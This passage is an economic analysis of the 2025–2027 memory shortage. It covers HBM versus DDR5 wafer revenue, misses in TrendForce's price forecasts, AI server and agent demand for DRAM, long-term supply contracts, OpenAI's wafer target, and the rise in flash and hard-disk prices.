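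HBM and DDR4 also diverged in the price of memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode. Over the same periods, the price of each gigabyte per second rose by 35% for HBM but fell by 55% for DDR4.

Ma and Patterson attribute the rise in HBM prices to manufacturing. The tallest stacks have grown from 4 dies in the first generation to 16 in HBM3E, and the dies have become denser, which makes the stacks harder to build and package. If each die has a 99% chance of surviving stacking and one bad die ruins the stack, about 92% of 8-die stacks will work, but only 85% of 16-die stacks. The maker has to recover the cost of the failed stacks from the ones it sells.

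The direction of these trends is more certain than their size. The HBM prices come from a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the price for 2025 was probably a forecast. The DDR4 figures rely on McCallum's list of retail prices, which ends in 2024, before the surge. HBM also improved over the period, so part of its price increase reflects faster memory.

The gap then narrowed because ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). But HBM makers and their customers agree on prices for a year at a time, so the makers couldn't raise HBM prices to keep up with the rest of the market in 2026 (Zafar, *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, 2026).

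This changed which product earned more from a wafer. Suppose a wafer can hold either 1,800 gigabytes of DDR5 or 600 gigabytes of HBM. If DDR5 sells for $3 per gigabyte and HBM for $13, a wafer of DDR5 brings in $5,400 and a wafer of HBM $7,800. If DDR5 then rises to $10 while a contract holds HBM at $13, the DDR5 wafer brings in $18,000 and the HBM wafer still brings in $7,800.

HBM began to earn less per wafer than 64GB DDR5 server modules in the first quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce estimate that Zafar reports. HBM's share of DRAM revenue also fell in the third quarter. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster.

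Memory makers went into the negotiations for 2027 in a strong position because, if an accelerator company refused a higher price for HBM4, they could earn more by using the same wafers for DDR5. That switch would also reduce the supply of HBM and push its price up further. In October 2026, a Counterpoint research director said HBM4 was heading towards $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte, according to TechRadar. This is near the middle of TrendForce's range for 2027.

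At $32 per gigabyte, HBM4 would cost about twice as much as the DDR5 in laptop modules, compared with more than four times as much in mid-2025. It could still bring in less revenue per wafer than DDR5. If a wafer yields a third as many gigabytes of HBM4 as of DDR5, HBM4 would have to sell for about $50 per gigabyte to match the revenue from DDR5 modules at $16.63, and TrendForce's range ends at $44. Memory makers therefore have good reason to push for prices at the upper end of that range or beyond.

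Annual HBM contracts probably delayed much of the price increase for accelerator companies by about a year, while companies buying ordinary server DRAM paid higher prices almost immediately. A cost estimate based on 2026 HBM contracts may therefore be too low for accelerators built in 2027.

Ma and Patterson expect the earlier divergence to hold in the long term despite the surge. Their argument is plausible because it depends on what the two kinds of memory cost to make. The price of ordinary DRAM caught up in 2026 mainly because profits on it rose, and the surge did not make stacking dies easier. If those profits fall back, the price gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM could widen again.

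### How far off were the forecasts?

TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It raised the forecast to 18–23% on 29 October, four weeks into the quarter, and by 27 November it had more than doubled that forecast, to 45–50%.

A PC maker that spent $100 million on DRAM in the third quarter would have budgeted about $110 million for the same quantity under the first forecast. Under the November forecast, it would have needed about $148 million, a third more than budgeted.

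Forecasts like this are difficult because buyers and makers are still negotiating while analysts write. TrendForce noted in October that suppliers were becoming more willing to raise quotes as cloud companies ordered more, and warned that another upward revision was likely. It correctly predicted that prices would rise and that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in early 2026, but it misjudged the size of the price increase, which hardware budgets depend on.

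The forecasts for late 2026 were steadier. At the start of October, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected a rise of 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and TrendForce had not changed that forecast by mid-November. For the third quarter, TrendForce had forecast a rise of 13–18%. Barclays data in TechRadar show that contract prices rose 20% for DDR5 and 24% for DDR4 over roughly the same months. If the periods match, the third-quarter forecast was again too low, but by much less than earlier ones.

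On 6 November, TrendForce expected price rises to accelerate in the first quarter of 2027, according to TechRadar. But by 18 November it was forecasting smaller rises in that quarter than in the one before.

GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) describes two scenarios that TrendForce published on 27 November. In the central one, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and begin to fall in the first quarter of 2028. In the weaker one, they begin to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027. Three weeks earlier, the outlook had been for faster price increases. TrendForce had become more cautious partly because buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, according to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

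An analyst in Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) expects the average DRAM prices of Samsung and SK hynix to be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. This is close to the forecast in the quarterly table, where the average price for 2027 is about 45% above the average for 2026, even though the quarterly rises shrink towards zero and the price rises by only about 19% between the fourth quarters of the two years. The increase in the annual average is larger because prices were still fairly low at the start of 2026, which pulls down the average for that year.

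권 reports that TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecast to $1.15 trillion, which is still 69% more than in 2026. By the same calculation, if prices rise 45%, makers would need to ship about 17% more bits to reach that figure.

An October report, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. A cut of that size in total output would be hard to reconcile with slowing price rises, so the sources were probably describing the memory left for smaller buyers without long-term agreements.

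Together, TrendForce's forecast ranges for the five quarters to the end of 2027 imply that ordinary DRAM will end that year 19–51% above its price in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's record suggests that this range is far too narrow. If the price exceeded the top of the range by as much as TrendForce missed in late 2025, it would be double its third-quarter level. Earlier busts cut prices by about half within a year or two. A forecast of AI hardware costs for late 2027 should therefore allow for a DRAM price between half and twice that of the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $8 to $30 per gigabyte based on Counterpoint's average.

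## Why does demand for AI raise the price of ordinary memory?

AI companies compete for ordinary DRAM in two ways. Their accelerators need HBM, which memory makers produce on the same wafers as DDR5, and their servers need large amounts of DDR5 and LPDDR5X. In 2026, server demand probably raised prices more than HBM did, because HBM's share of DRAM wafers grew by only about four percentage points. Phone and PC makers couldn't pay as much as cloud companies, so they got less memory and shipped about a fifth fewer devices.

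### How HBM reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM

Memory makers can't quickly process more wafers, since a new fab takes years to build. Worldwide DRAM capacity in 2025 was about 2.25 million wafers a month, according to a projection in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*. But makers can change what they make on those wafers. Converting a DDR line to HBM mainly requires extra tools to etch vertical holes through the silicon, fill them with metal and add tiny solder bumps to both sides of the wafer (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

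The trade ratio is the number of bits of ordinary DRAM that a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) gives a ratio of roughly 3. It is this high partly because HBM's vertical connections take up space. According to Patel and colleagues, an SK hynix HBM3 die holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre and one of the company's DDR4 dies holds 0.296, so the same number of bits needs 1.85 times the area as HBM.

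Failed stacks raise the ratio further. If each die has a 99% chance of surviving stacking, about 89% of 12-die stacks work, which brings the ratio to 2.1. Most of the rest probably comes from dies that fail before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider the bigger problem.

Suppose the industry has 100 wafers, and each can hold one unit of ordinary DRAM. If makers move 10 wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of 3, the supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%. Those 10 wafers produce only 3.3 units of HBM, so total output falls by 6.7% although every fab is as busy as before.

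TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of wafers and bits at the three largest makers, from which the trade ratio follows:

| Year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

In 2026, HBM uses 22% of DRAM wafers and produces 9% of the bits, so an HBM wafer yields 0.41 times the average number of bits. An ordinary wafer yields 1.17 times the average (91 ÷ 78), or 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. Because the shares are rounded, the increase in this ratio between 2025 and 2026 may not be real. TrendForce expects the larger dies of newer HBM generations to displace more ordinary DRAM, which should raise the ratio. Yole Group's estimate already goes as high as 4.

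If total wafers and bits per wafer had stayed the same, the shift towards HBM in 2026 would have cut the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 5% (from 82 of every 100 wafers to 78). The forecast for 2027 implies a further 10% cut. The effect over several years is larger. HBM used only 2% of wafers until recently, according to an article by David Oks summarised in *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026), so makers now use about a fifth fewer wafers for ordinary DRAM than they would if HBM had stayed at 2%.

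But total output also grew. If DRAM shipments rose 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as Counterpoint's figures suggest, and HBM's share of bits went from 8% to 9%, the supply of ordinary DRAM grew by about 3%. Prices more than quadrupled in that year, so demand for ordinary DRAM must have grown much faster than supply.

### Why AI agents need ordinary DRAM

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug. An accelerator runs the model, which outputs each next step, but an ordinary processor opens the files, compiles the program and runs the tests. The server keeps the data for that work in DRAM. If each agent needs 4 gigabytes, a server running 500 agents at once needs 2 terabytes, more than twice what a typical non-AI server held in 2025.

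Agents also have long conversations with the model, and while a conversation is waiting, a server can move its KV cache from HBM to cheaper DRAM. TechInsights' *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) attributes the growing need for ordinary memory to agents, prompts of up to millions of tokens, and servers that handle thousands of sessions at once.

AI data centres therefore need more processors for each accelerator. They have gone from one processor per four accelerators to one per two and are moving towards equal numbers, according to Counterpoint data in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each processor also has more memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each one has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation.

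If a data centre made both changes, its DRAM per accelerator would grow sixfold, from 0.125 to 0.75 terabytes. For a company that already used Nvidia's previous racks, the increase is closer to threefold, because those racks had one processor for every two accelerators.

Counterpoint also found that DDR revenue rose by 500% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and LPDDR revenue by nearly 400%. HBM revenue about doubled while total DRAM revenue grew to 4.69 times its earlier level, so HBM's share fell by more than half (2 ÷ 4.69 = 0.43). Much of this shift was due to price, since HBM was still selling under annual contracts. The revenue figures alone therefore don't show that agents used more memory.

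In the second quarter of 2026, memory makers allocated most of their additional capacity to servers, according to Evertiq. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) gives an initial forecast that the supply of standard server modules will grow by only 15–20% in 2027, well below the growth in server processors. These figures don't separate agents from other server work, so agents' share of the increase is uncertain.

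### How the shortage reached phones and PCs

Phones, PCs and servers use different DRAM products, but makers can produce all of them on the same wafers. If cloud companies offer more for server memory, a phone maker has to match their offer or get less memory. TrendForce (2025) observed in November that cloud companies' willingness to pay was forcing other buyers to raise their offers.

Suppose cloud companies buy 50 of the 100 units of memory that the industry makes, and then want 60. If supply doesn't change, only 40 units are left for everyone else, 20% fewer than before. The price has to rise until those other buyers reduce their purchases by that much.

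Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, according to TechRadar's report on the third quarter of 2026. The average price of DRAM rose about 4.5-fold over the year. If memory prices caused the whole fall, each doubling of the price reduced shipments by only about 10%. That weak response would explain why a modest shortage could raise prices so much. This is a rough estimate, because other causes may have contributed to the fall and some companies also put less memory in each device.

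The fall was much larger than analysts had expected. In February 2026, *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) cited a forecast that smartphone shipments would decline by 2.1% that year. Burch also expected basic phones to drop from 8 gigabytes of memory to 4.

Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up a larger share of their price. At Counterpoint's average prices, 4 gigabytes of DRAM cost about $14 in the third quarter of 2025 and $61 a year later. That $47 increase is nearly half the price of a $100 phone. For a $1,000 phone with 12 gigabytes, the increase is $142, or 14% of the price. Willison notes that the shortage is already affecting phones under $100, which are especially important in Africa and South Asia.

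Samsung sells memory and also needs it for its own phones. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, while its mobile and network division made a loss.

PC makers couldn't easily switch to older memory either, because the big makers had been reducing DDR4 production. Counterpoint linked the shortages in the third quarter of 2025 to these cuts (LaPedus, *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*). The cuts would probably have happened without AI, but they removed a cheaper alternative just as AI demand was growing. Nanya, which still makes older DRAM, increased its revenue by 60% in the third quarter of 2026 alone (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

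Some companies are considering DDR5 modules with half the usual number of chips. Ke, who works for the PC component maker Gigabyte, estimates that halving the chips and the data connection would slow office work by 2–8%, but would slow running a language model on the PC's processor by 40–60%.

### How expensive DDR5 raised the price of HBM

Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM purchases in May 2025, when memory was still plentiful. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), early 2026 prices for HBM3E were much lower than 2025 prices. Then DDR5 prices rose sharply, and some makers moved capacity back to DDR5. This limited the supply of HBM and gave makers more power to renegotiate contracts whose prices now looked too low.

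The renegotiations seem to have had limited success. TrendForce expected HBM3E prices to rise slightly in 2026, but the average price of HBM in the second quarter was lower than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in GamesBeat. HBM3E had become cheaper, and the more expensive HBM4 had launched late.

Memory makers continued to increase HBM's share of wafers in 2026, although a wafer of DDR5 server modules had earned more than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter. They had annual contracts to fulfil and reason to expect higher HBM prices in 2027. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that the average price of HBM will rise by 121% that year, partly because HBM4 will make up more of the total. Samsung has already sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, and SK hynix reports that customers want more than twice what it can supply.

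While wafers are scarce, a rise in the price of either HBM or DDR5 pushes up the price of the other. A forecast that treats them as separate markets will miss this effect.

### How long-term agreements moved the shortage to smaller buyers

*마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, described the long-term memory agreements used until recently as 12-month handshakes that didn't oblige customers to buy anything.

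The new agreements usually last about five years and are hard for customers to get out of. Micron had signed 16 by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Customers have to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it, and have provided $22 billion in guarantees, including $18 billion in cash. Fourteen of the agreements have a combined minimum value of about $100 billion, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026).

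Most of Micron's agreements set a minimum and a maximum price. In the largest ones, the maximum for existing products is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. TrendForce's forecasts imply contract prices about 30% higher by the fourth quarter, so the maximum would then be about 23% below the market price.

Samsung plans to sell 60–70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity under five-year agreements that it can extend every year. By the end of July it had signed with five large data-centre customers and was finishing talks with five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*).

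Accounts of the price terms differ, probably because the terms vary by customer. A Goldman Sachs comparison in 虎嗅网's *存储行业的定价权正在经历一次系统性重组* (2026) indicates that Samsung's agreements limit price falls to 5% a quarter, or about 19% a year, but don't limit rises. TrendForce reports that agreements with several US cloud companies restrict price increases, and that price ceilings cover about half of purchases. Price growth has slowed since mid-2026, which suggests that ceilings are common.

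The same Goldman Sachs comparison estimates that long-term agreements covered 20–30% of output between 2023 and 2025 and more than half in 2026. These agreements shift the shortage onto buyers who don't have them. Suppose makers can supply 100 units and buyers want 120. If every order is cut by the same proportion, each buyer gets 17% less than it wants. But if long-term agreements guarantee cloud companies the 60 units they want, only 40 are left for the other buyers, who also want 60 and so get a third less than they want.

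TrendForce expected most server DRAM price increases from the third quarter of 2026 to apply to customers without agreements and to purchases beyond the agreed volume. Cloud companies with agreements also have little reason to buy less when the market price rises, because they must pay for the agreed volume anyway. The agreements therefore protect the largest AI companies' budgets but raise prices for everyone else.

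### Did OpenAI reserve 40% of the world's DRAM?

OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". The companies had signed letters of intent, according to DIGITIMES, and Jie describes the number as a production target, not a binding order. News reports in October 2025 wrongly suggested that OpenAI had secured up to 40% of the world's DRAM for Stargate, its data-centre project.

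The 40% comes from dividing OpenAI's future target of 900,000 wafers a month by the 2.25 million a month that the whole industry could process in 2025. According to Burch, a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029. If that were the total for the year, it would be only 75,000 a month, or about 3% of 2025 capacity. But OpenAI's announcement gives a monthly figure, so the adviser probably meant that orders would reach 900,000 a month in 2029.

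OpenAI's target for 2029 would require more than two-thirds of the DRAM capacity that Samsung and SK hynix had in early 2026, when together they could process about 1.3 million wafers a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met both companies again at the end of October 2026, but none of the three companies announced a new supply agreement, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

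Burch argues that OpenAI was buying far more memory than it needed, possibly to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. Burch compares 10.8 million wafers, a year's supply at the target rate, with the 3 million he estimates 10 gigawatts of data centres would need. However, he mistakenly multiplies the number of accelerators by the memory on a board that holds two of them, so the estimate should be 1.5 million.

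Correcting the mistake makes the gap look bigger, but the argument fails anyway because OpenAI hadn't bought the 10.8 million wafers. Burch's estimate also leaves out the ordinary servers that agents need.

The announcement may still have affected prices. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that the market treated the letters as real orders, and other companies may have rushed to buy memory as a result. But the announcement can't have started the shortage. TrendForce dates the change in supply and demand to the third quarter of 2025, which ended the day before OpenAI's announcement on 1 October.

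### Shortage, restraint or stockpiling?

The low stocks of late 2025 are good evidence of a physical shortage. In July 2025 there was enough DRAM in stock to last 9.5 weeks, according to Burch, but by early December there was only enough for three weeks. In the glut of early 2023 there had been enough for 31 weeks.

The memory makers' cautious investment is a convincing explanation of why the industry had so little spare capacity in 2025. In Oks's account, the surviving companies watched their rivals go bankrupt and learned that it's safer to build too little capacity than too much. The losses of 2023 would have reinforced that lesson. Some people blame the makers for the shortage, but investing cautiously in earlier years is different from holding back chips that the fabs could make now.

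A maker that held back chips would lose the unusually high profit on every gigabyte it didn't produce. It would gain only if the higher price on its remaining sales more than made up for this loss, and its rivals could take advantage by selling more. Idle production lines or an agreement between the makers would be evidence of deliberate restriction. Burch does report that Korean makers were storing working machines they would normally have sold to smaller rivals, but attributes this to fear of US retaliation for supplying companies with links to China.

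The evidence for stockpiling is stronger. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* describes buyers as "aggressively accumulating inventory". In the second quarter of 2026, a shortage of server processors delayed the assembly of new servers, so US cloud companies had DRAM they couldn't use yet. They kept buying because they expected an even tighter market in 2027, and ordered more modules even after signing long-term agreements.

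Stockpiling can add a lot to demand. If buyers increase their stocks from four weeks of use to eight over a year, they buy an extra four weeks' worth, which raises demand that year by about 8%. This is more than the 5% of ordinary DRAM supply that the shift to HBM displaced in 2026.

The most likely explanation combines all three. Makers had invested too little after the 2023 bust, AI demand then exceeded what they could produce, and buyers made the shortage worse by stocking up. The physical shortage probably contributed most, because data centres' need for ordinary DRAM was growing much faster than its supply.

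How much memory cloud companies have stockpiled matters for prices in 2027, because demand from stockpiling disappears once buyers have enough. If doubling the price reduces demand by about 10%, as the fall in phone and PC shipments suggests, losing the extra 8% of demand from stockpiling could lower the market price by about 40%. Long-term agreements would slow the fall for the buyers they cover, but a company buying at market prices could see its memory costs drop quickly even if AI companies used as much memory as before.

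## Why did flash storage and hard disks rise too?

Flash and hard disks became more expensive because AI companies wanted much more storage and manufacturers were reluctant to build capacity for it. HBM doesn't compete with either for production lines. Contract prices for flash rose for 21 months in a row, and data centres paid about 30% more per terabyte of hard disk in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Flash is now a noticeable part of an AI cluster's cost, but disks make up only 1–2% of it.

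### Flash prices since 2020

Flash went through the same pandemic boom and bust as DRAM. When PC and phone sales fell in 2022, makers had large stocks they couldn't sell. Kioxia, a Japanese company that makes only flash, announced that it would cut production by 30% from October 2022, and Samsung reduced its memory output in 2023. Prices then recovered for a while but were falling again by the end of 2024.

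News reports usually follow the contract price of a 128Gb MLC chip, an older type of flash used in memory cards and USB sticks. DRAMeXchange's average for it was about $2 in December 2024. By September 2026 it was $30.61, and it stayed there in October, ending the 21-month run of increases, according to TechRadar. The 8% fall in November brought it to about $28.

That fifteenfold rise is a poor guide to what AI companies pay. The 16-gigabyte chip peaked at $1.91 per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives a price of $22,600 for a 30-terabyte data-centre SSD, or $0.75 per gigabyte for a finished drive. MLC stores two bits in each memory cell, while data-centre drives mostly use TLC and QLC, which store three and four. The MLC price probably includes a premium for a product near the end of its life, as with DDR3.

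TrendForce's forecasts for flash contract prices as a whole show a smaller rise in late 2026 and then a turn:

| Quarter | Forecast change from previous quarter | Forecast published |
|---|---|---|
| 3Q26 | +10–15% | July 2026 |
| 4Q26 | +15–20% | October 2026 |
| 4Q26, revised | +8–13% | November 2026 |
| 1Q27 | 0–5% fall | November 2026 |

TrendForce described the third-quarter rise as noticeably slower than those before it, but the forecast may have been too low. 凤凰网's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026) reports that the five largest listed flash makers increased their revenue by 25.2% that quarter, to $86.25 billion. If prices rose 12.5%, the makers must also have shipped about 11% more flash or sold a more expensive mix of products. Kioxia's revenue grew 40%, mainly because it raised prices across its whole range.

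The October forecast in the table comes from Evertiq, and the two November forecasts come from Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Between the October and November forecasts, spot prices fell 20% in two weeks (TechSpot, *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks*, 2026). Distributors were trying to clear their stocks, and Chinese cloud companies had cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than US companies had added. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers believed there was still demand but prices could go no higher.

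### Why flash became scarce

Fabs make flash and DRAM on different production lines, so a maker can't quickly convert a line from one to the other. But Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both, so the two products compete for each company's limited money, engineers and factory space. Each company has good reason to put these into DRAM while DRAM earns more.

TrendForce expects flash makers to invest $29.9 billion in 2027, 26.7% more than in 2026, according to Evertiq. That puts their 2026 investment at about $23.6 billion. The five largest listed makers took in that much revenue in less than four weeks of the third quarter. The preference for DRAM can't fully explain why investment was so low relative to revenue, because Kioxia and the American company SanDisk don't make DRAM. They probably feared another glut like that of 2022 and 2023.

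The DRAM shortage also limited flash supply directly, because many SSDs use DRAM to hold an index of where data is stored. In July 2026, TrendForce found that a lack of DRAM was restricting the supply of small, fast data-centre SSDs. Higher expected sales of flash drives also added to DRAM demand. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that makers of QLC drives raised their sales outlook in the autumn and needed more DRAM chips for those drives.

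AI companies need storage for checkpoints as well as training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights and of the running totals that the training method keeps for each weight, and a cluster saves one regularly during training. If that takes 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights fills 14 terabytes. A hundred of them fill 1,400 terabytes, which costs about $1.05 million on flash at $750 per terabyte, or $24,000 on disks at $17 per terabyte. It therefore makes sense to write new checkpoints to flash, which is faster and keeps the accelerators idle for less time, and then move older ones to disk.

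Inference has become the more important source of growth. 凤凰网 reports that TrendForce attributes the third-quarter increase mainly to AI inference and agents, which need SSDs for retrieval and for storing any KV cache that overflows from DRAM. In retrieval, a system searches a database for documents relevant to a question before the model answers.

Suppose a long conversation has a 20-gigabyte KV cache, and the user goes to lunch. The server could delete the cache and recompute it later, but that would use accelerator time. Keeping it in DRAM takes up about $300 worth of memory at Counterpoint's average price, while the same space on an SSD costs about $15. At the speeds given earlier, reading it back from the SSD takes two seconds. A hard disk would take up only 34 cents' worth of space, but reading the cache back would take 80 seconds.

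Seagate, the largest disk maker, argues that disks should hold some of this data too. In Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Mosley, cited a white paper written with SK hynix, which found that spreading the KV cache across memory, SSDs and disks let companies keep more context and recompute less. Seagate has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible for conversations that have been idle for days, or for systems that spread each cache over dozens of disks and read them at once. SSDs are a better fit for conversations that resume after a short break, such as lunch.

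### What data centres pay for hard disks

Seagate reports its data-centre revenue and the capacity it ships, so dividing revenue by capacity gives an average price. In the quarter to June 2026, data centres paid $2.9 billion for 195 exabytes (195 million terabytes), or $14.90 per terabyte. Figures for the quarter to September come from ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026), and those for earlier quarters are calculated from the growth rates in the two sources.

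| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Exabytes | Dollars per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $1.8 billion | 136 | 13.5 |
| September 2025 | $2.1 billion | 159 | 13.1 |
| March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 176 | 14.1 |
| June 2026 | $2.9 billion | 195 | 14.9 |
| September 2026 | $3.4 billion | 198 | 17.2 |

Rounding could move each price by about 2%. Backblaze paid $14.40 per terabyte in November 2022, so disks were slightly cheaper in 2025 than in late 2022 and clearly more expensive by late 2026. About half of the rise since September 2025 came in the last quarter. Across the whole disk industry, including consumer drives, the average price per gigabyte rose 14% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026).

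A 31% rise in a year is small next to DRAM's 4.5-fold increase. One reason is that Seagate shipped 24% more capacity to data centres over that year, while total DRAM shipments grew only about 4%. Another is that most large customers buy under long contracts, so Seagate can raise their prices only at renewal. Its contracts already set prices for all of 2027, so its average price will probably keep rising for a while as cheaper contracts expire, even if demand weakens.

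Buyers without such contracts fared worse. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the prices of both SSDs and hard disks had doubled by September 2026. Disk makers were serving data centres first, which left too few general-purpose drives for PC makers and other customers. In June, *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (TechNews 科技新報, 2026) reported that contract prices for hard disks had risen for five quarters in a row.

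The wait for disks also got longer. In mid-2025 Western Digital, the second-largest maker, had 52-week lead times and firm orders for the following year from its five biggest cloud customers, according to Fintool. Its price per terabyte was still falling slightly, so the queue formed before the price rose. By October 2025 Seagate had committed most of its high-capacity production through 2026, as Alpha Spread's *Seagate Technology Holdings PLC* reports. A year later it had allocated most of that production into 2028, and some agreements ran to 2030. Mosley told analysts that customers had already booked anything Seagate could make beyond its plan, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the October call.

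### Why disk makers didn't build more drives

After a series of mergers, only three companies still make hard disks. 虎嗅网 puts their shares of 2025 revenue at about 47% for Seagate, 42% for Western Digital and 11% for Toshiba. Disk sales had been shrinking for years as PCs switched to SSDs, so none of them had much reason to add factories. Demand for nearline disks is now growing by 40–50% a year and supply by 30–35%, which leaves a gap of about 300 exabytes in 2026, one and a half times what Seagate ships to data centres in a quarter.

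Seagate wants to close the gap by putting more data on each disk while making about the same number of drives. Its newer drives use heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly heats the spot being written. The heat lets the drive write smaller bits on a material that holds them stably once it cools. The largest of these drives hold 44 terabytes. Seagate plans to spend only 4–6% of its revenue on new equipment and expects its nearline capacity shipments to grow by about 25% a year, well below 虎嗅网's estimate of demand growth. Toshiba is expanding, but 虎嗅网 estimates this would raise its share only to 16.8%.

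This restraint has been very profitable. Seagate's gross margin rose from 40.1% in the quarter to September 2025, then a company record (Seagate, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), to 57.8% a year later (鲍, *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*, 2026). Western Digital's margin was just over 40% in mid-2025, and the company has forecast 55–56% for the quarter to September 2026.

Seagate's revenue per terabyte across all its sales, including consumer drives, rose from $14.45 to $19.24 in the year to September 2026, while the cost of making a terabyte fell from $8.75 to $8.21. The whole price rise therefore went into gross profit, which nearly doubled per terabyte. Seagate says that the decline in its production costs has slowed from 15% a year to mid-single digits because it pays more for components from outside suppliers.

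AI's contribution to the price rise is harder to establish for hard disks than for DRAM. About 80% of cloud data is stored on hard disks, according to 虎嗅网, and much of it is unrelated to AI. Seagate mentions video and other traditional uses alongside AI.

### Could buyers switch between disks and flash?

A cloud company facing a year's wait for disks in 2025 could instead buy large QLC flash drives, which take up less space and use less power. That probably helped start the rise in flash prices. But 虎嗅网 estimates that switching saves money only when flash costs no more than two to three times as much per gigabyte as disk, and in 2026 it cost about 20 times as much. Substitution therefore can't explain why flash prices kept rising through 2026.

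By then, some buyers were probably switching back to disks because flash was expensive. Seagate attributed part of the growth in its sales outside data centres to rising flash prices.

The size of the price gap depends on who is buying. The 18.6-fold difference that Tom's Hardware reports implies a disk price of about $40 per terabyte, more than twice Seagate's data-centre average. The comparison probably uses prices for smaller buyers, and a large cloud company would likely pay less for both products.

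### How much does storage add to the cost of an AI cluster?

For a rough estimate, suppose the eight-accelerator server described earlier needs 30 terabytes of flash and 300 terabytes of disk in addition to its HBM and DDR5. These amounts include its share of the cluster's common storage. The estimate uses an HBM price of $14 per gigabyte, about four times the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2025, because HBM's price stayed fairly stable into 2026.

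| Component | Amount | Dollars per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1.6 TB | 14 | $22,400 |
| DDR5 | 3 TB | 15.20 | $45,600 |
| Flash | 30 TB | 0.75 | $22,600 |
| Hard disks | 300 TB | 0.017 | $5,100 |

If the server and its share of the networking cost $500,000, flash is about 4.5% of the total and disks 1%. The amounts of storage are assumptions, and a cluster that keeps a lot of KV cache on SSDs could easily need twice as much flash.

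Flash's share appears larger in the spending of the big cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash together account for 47% of these companies' capital spending in 2026. Flash made up about 30% of combined DRAM and flash revenue in the third quarter. If cloud companies buy the two in the same proportion, flash is about 14% of their capital spending. That share is probably too high for an AI cluster, because the spending also covers ordinary cloud servers and drives bought for stock.

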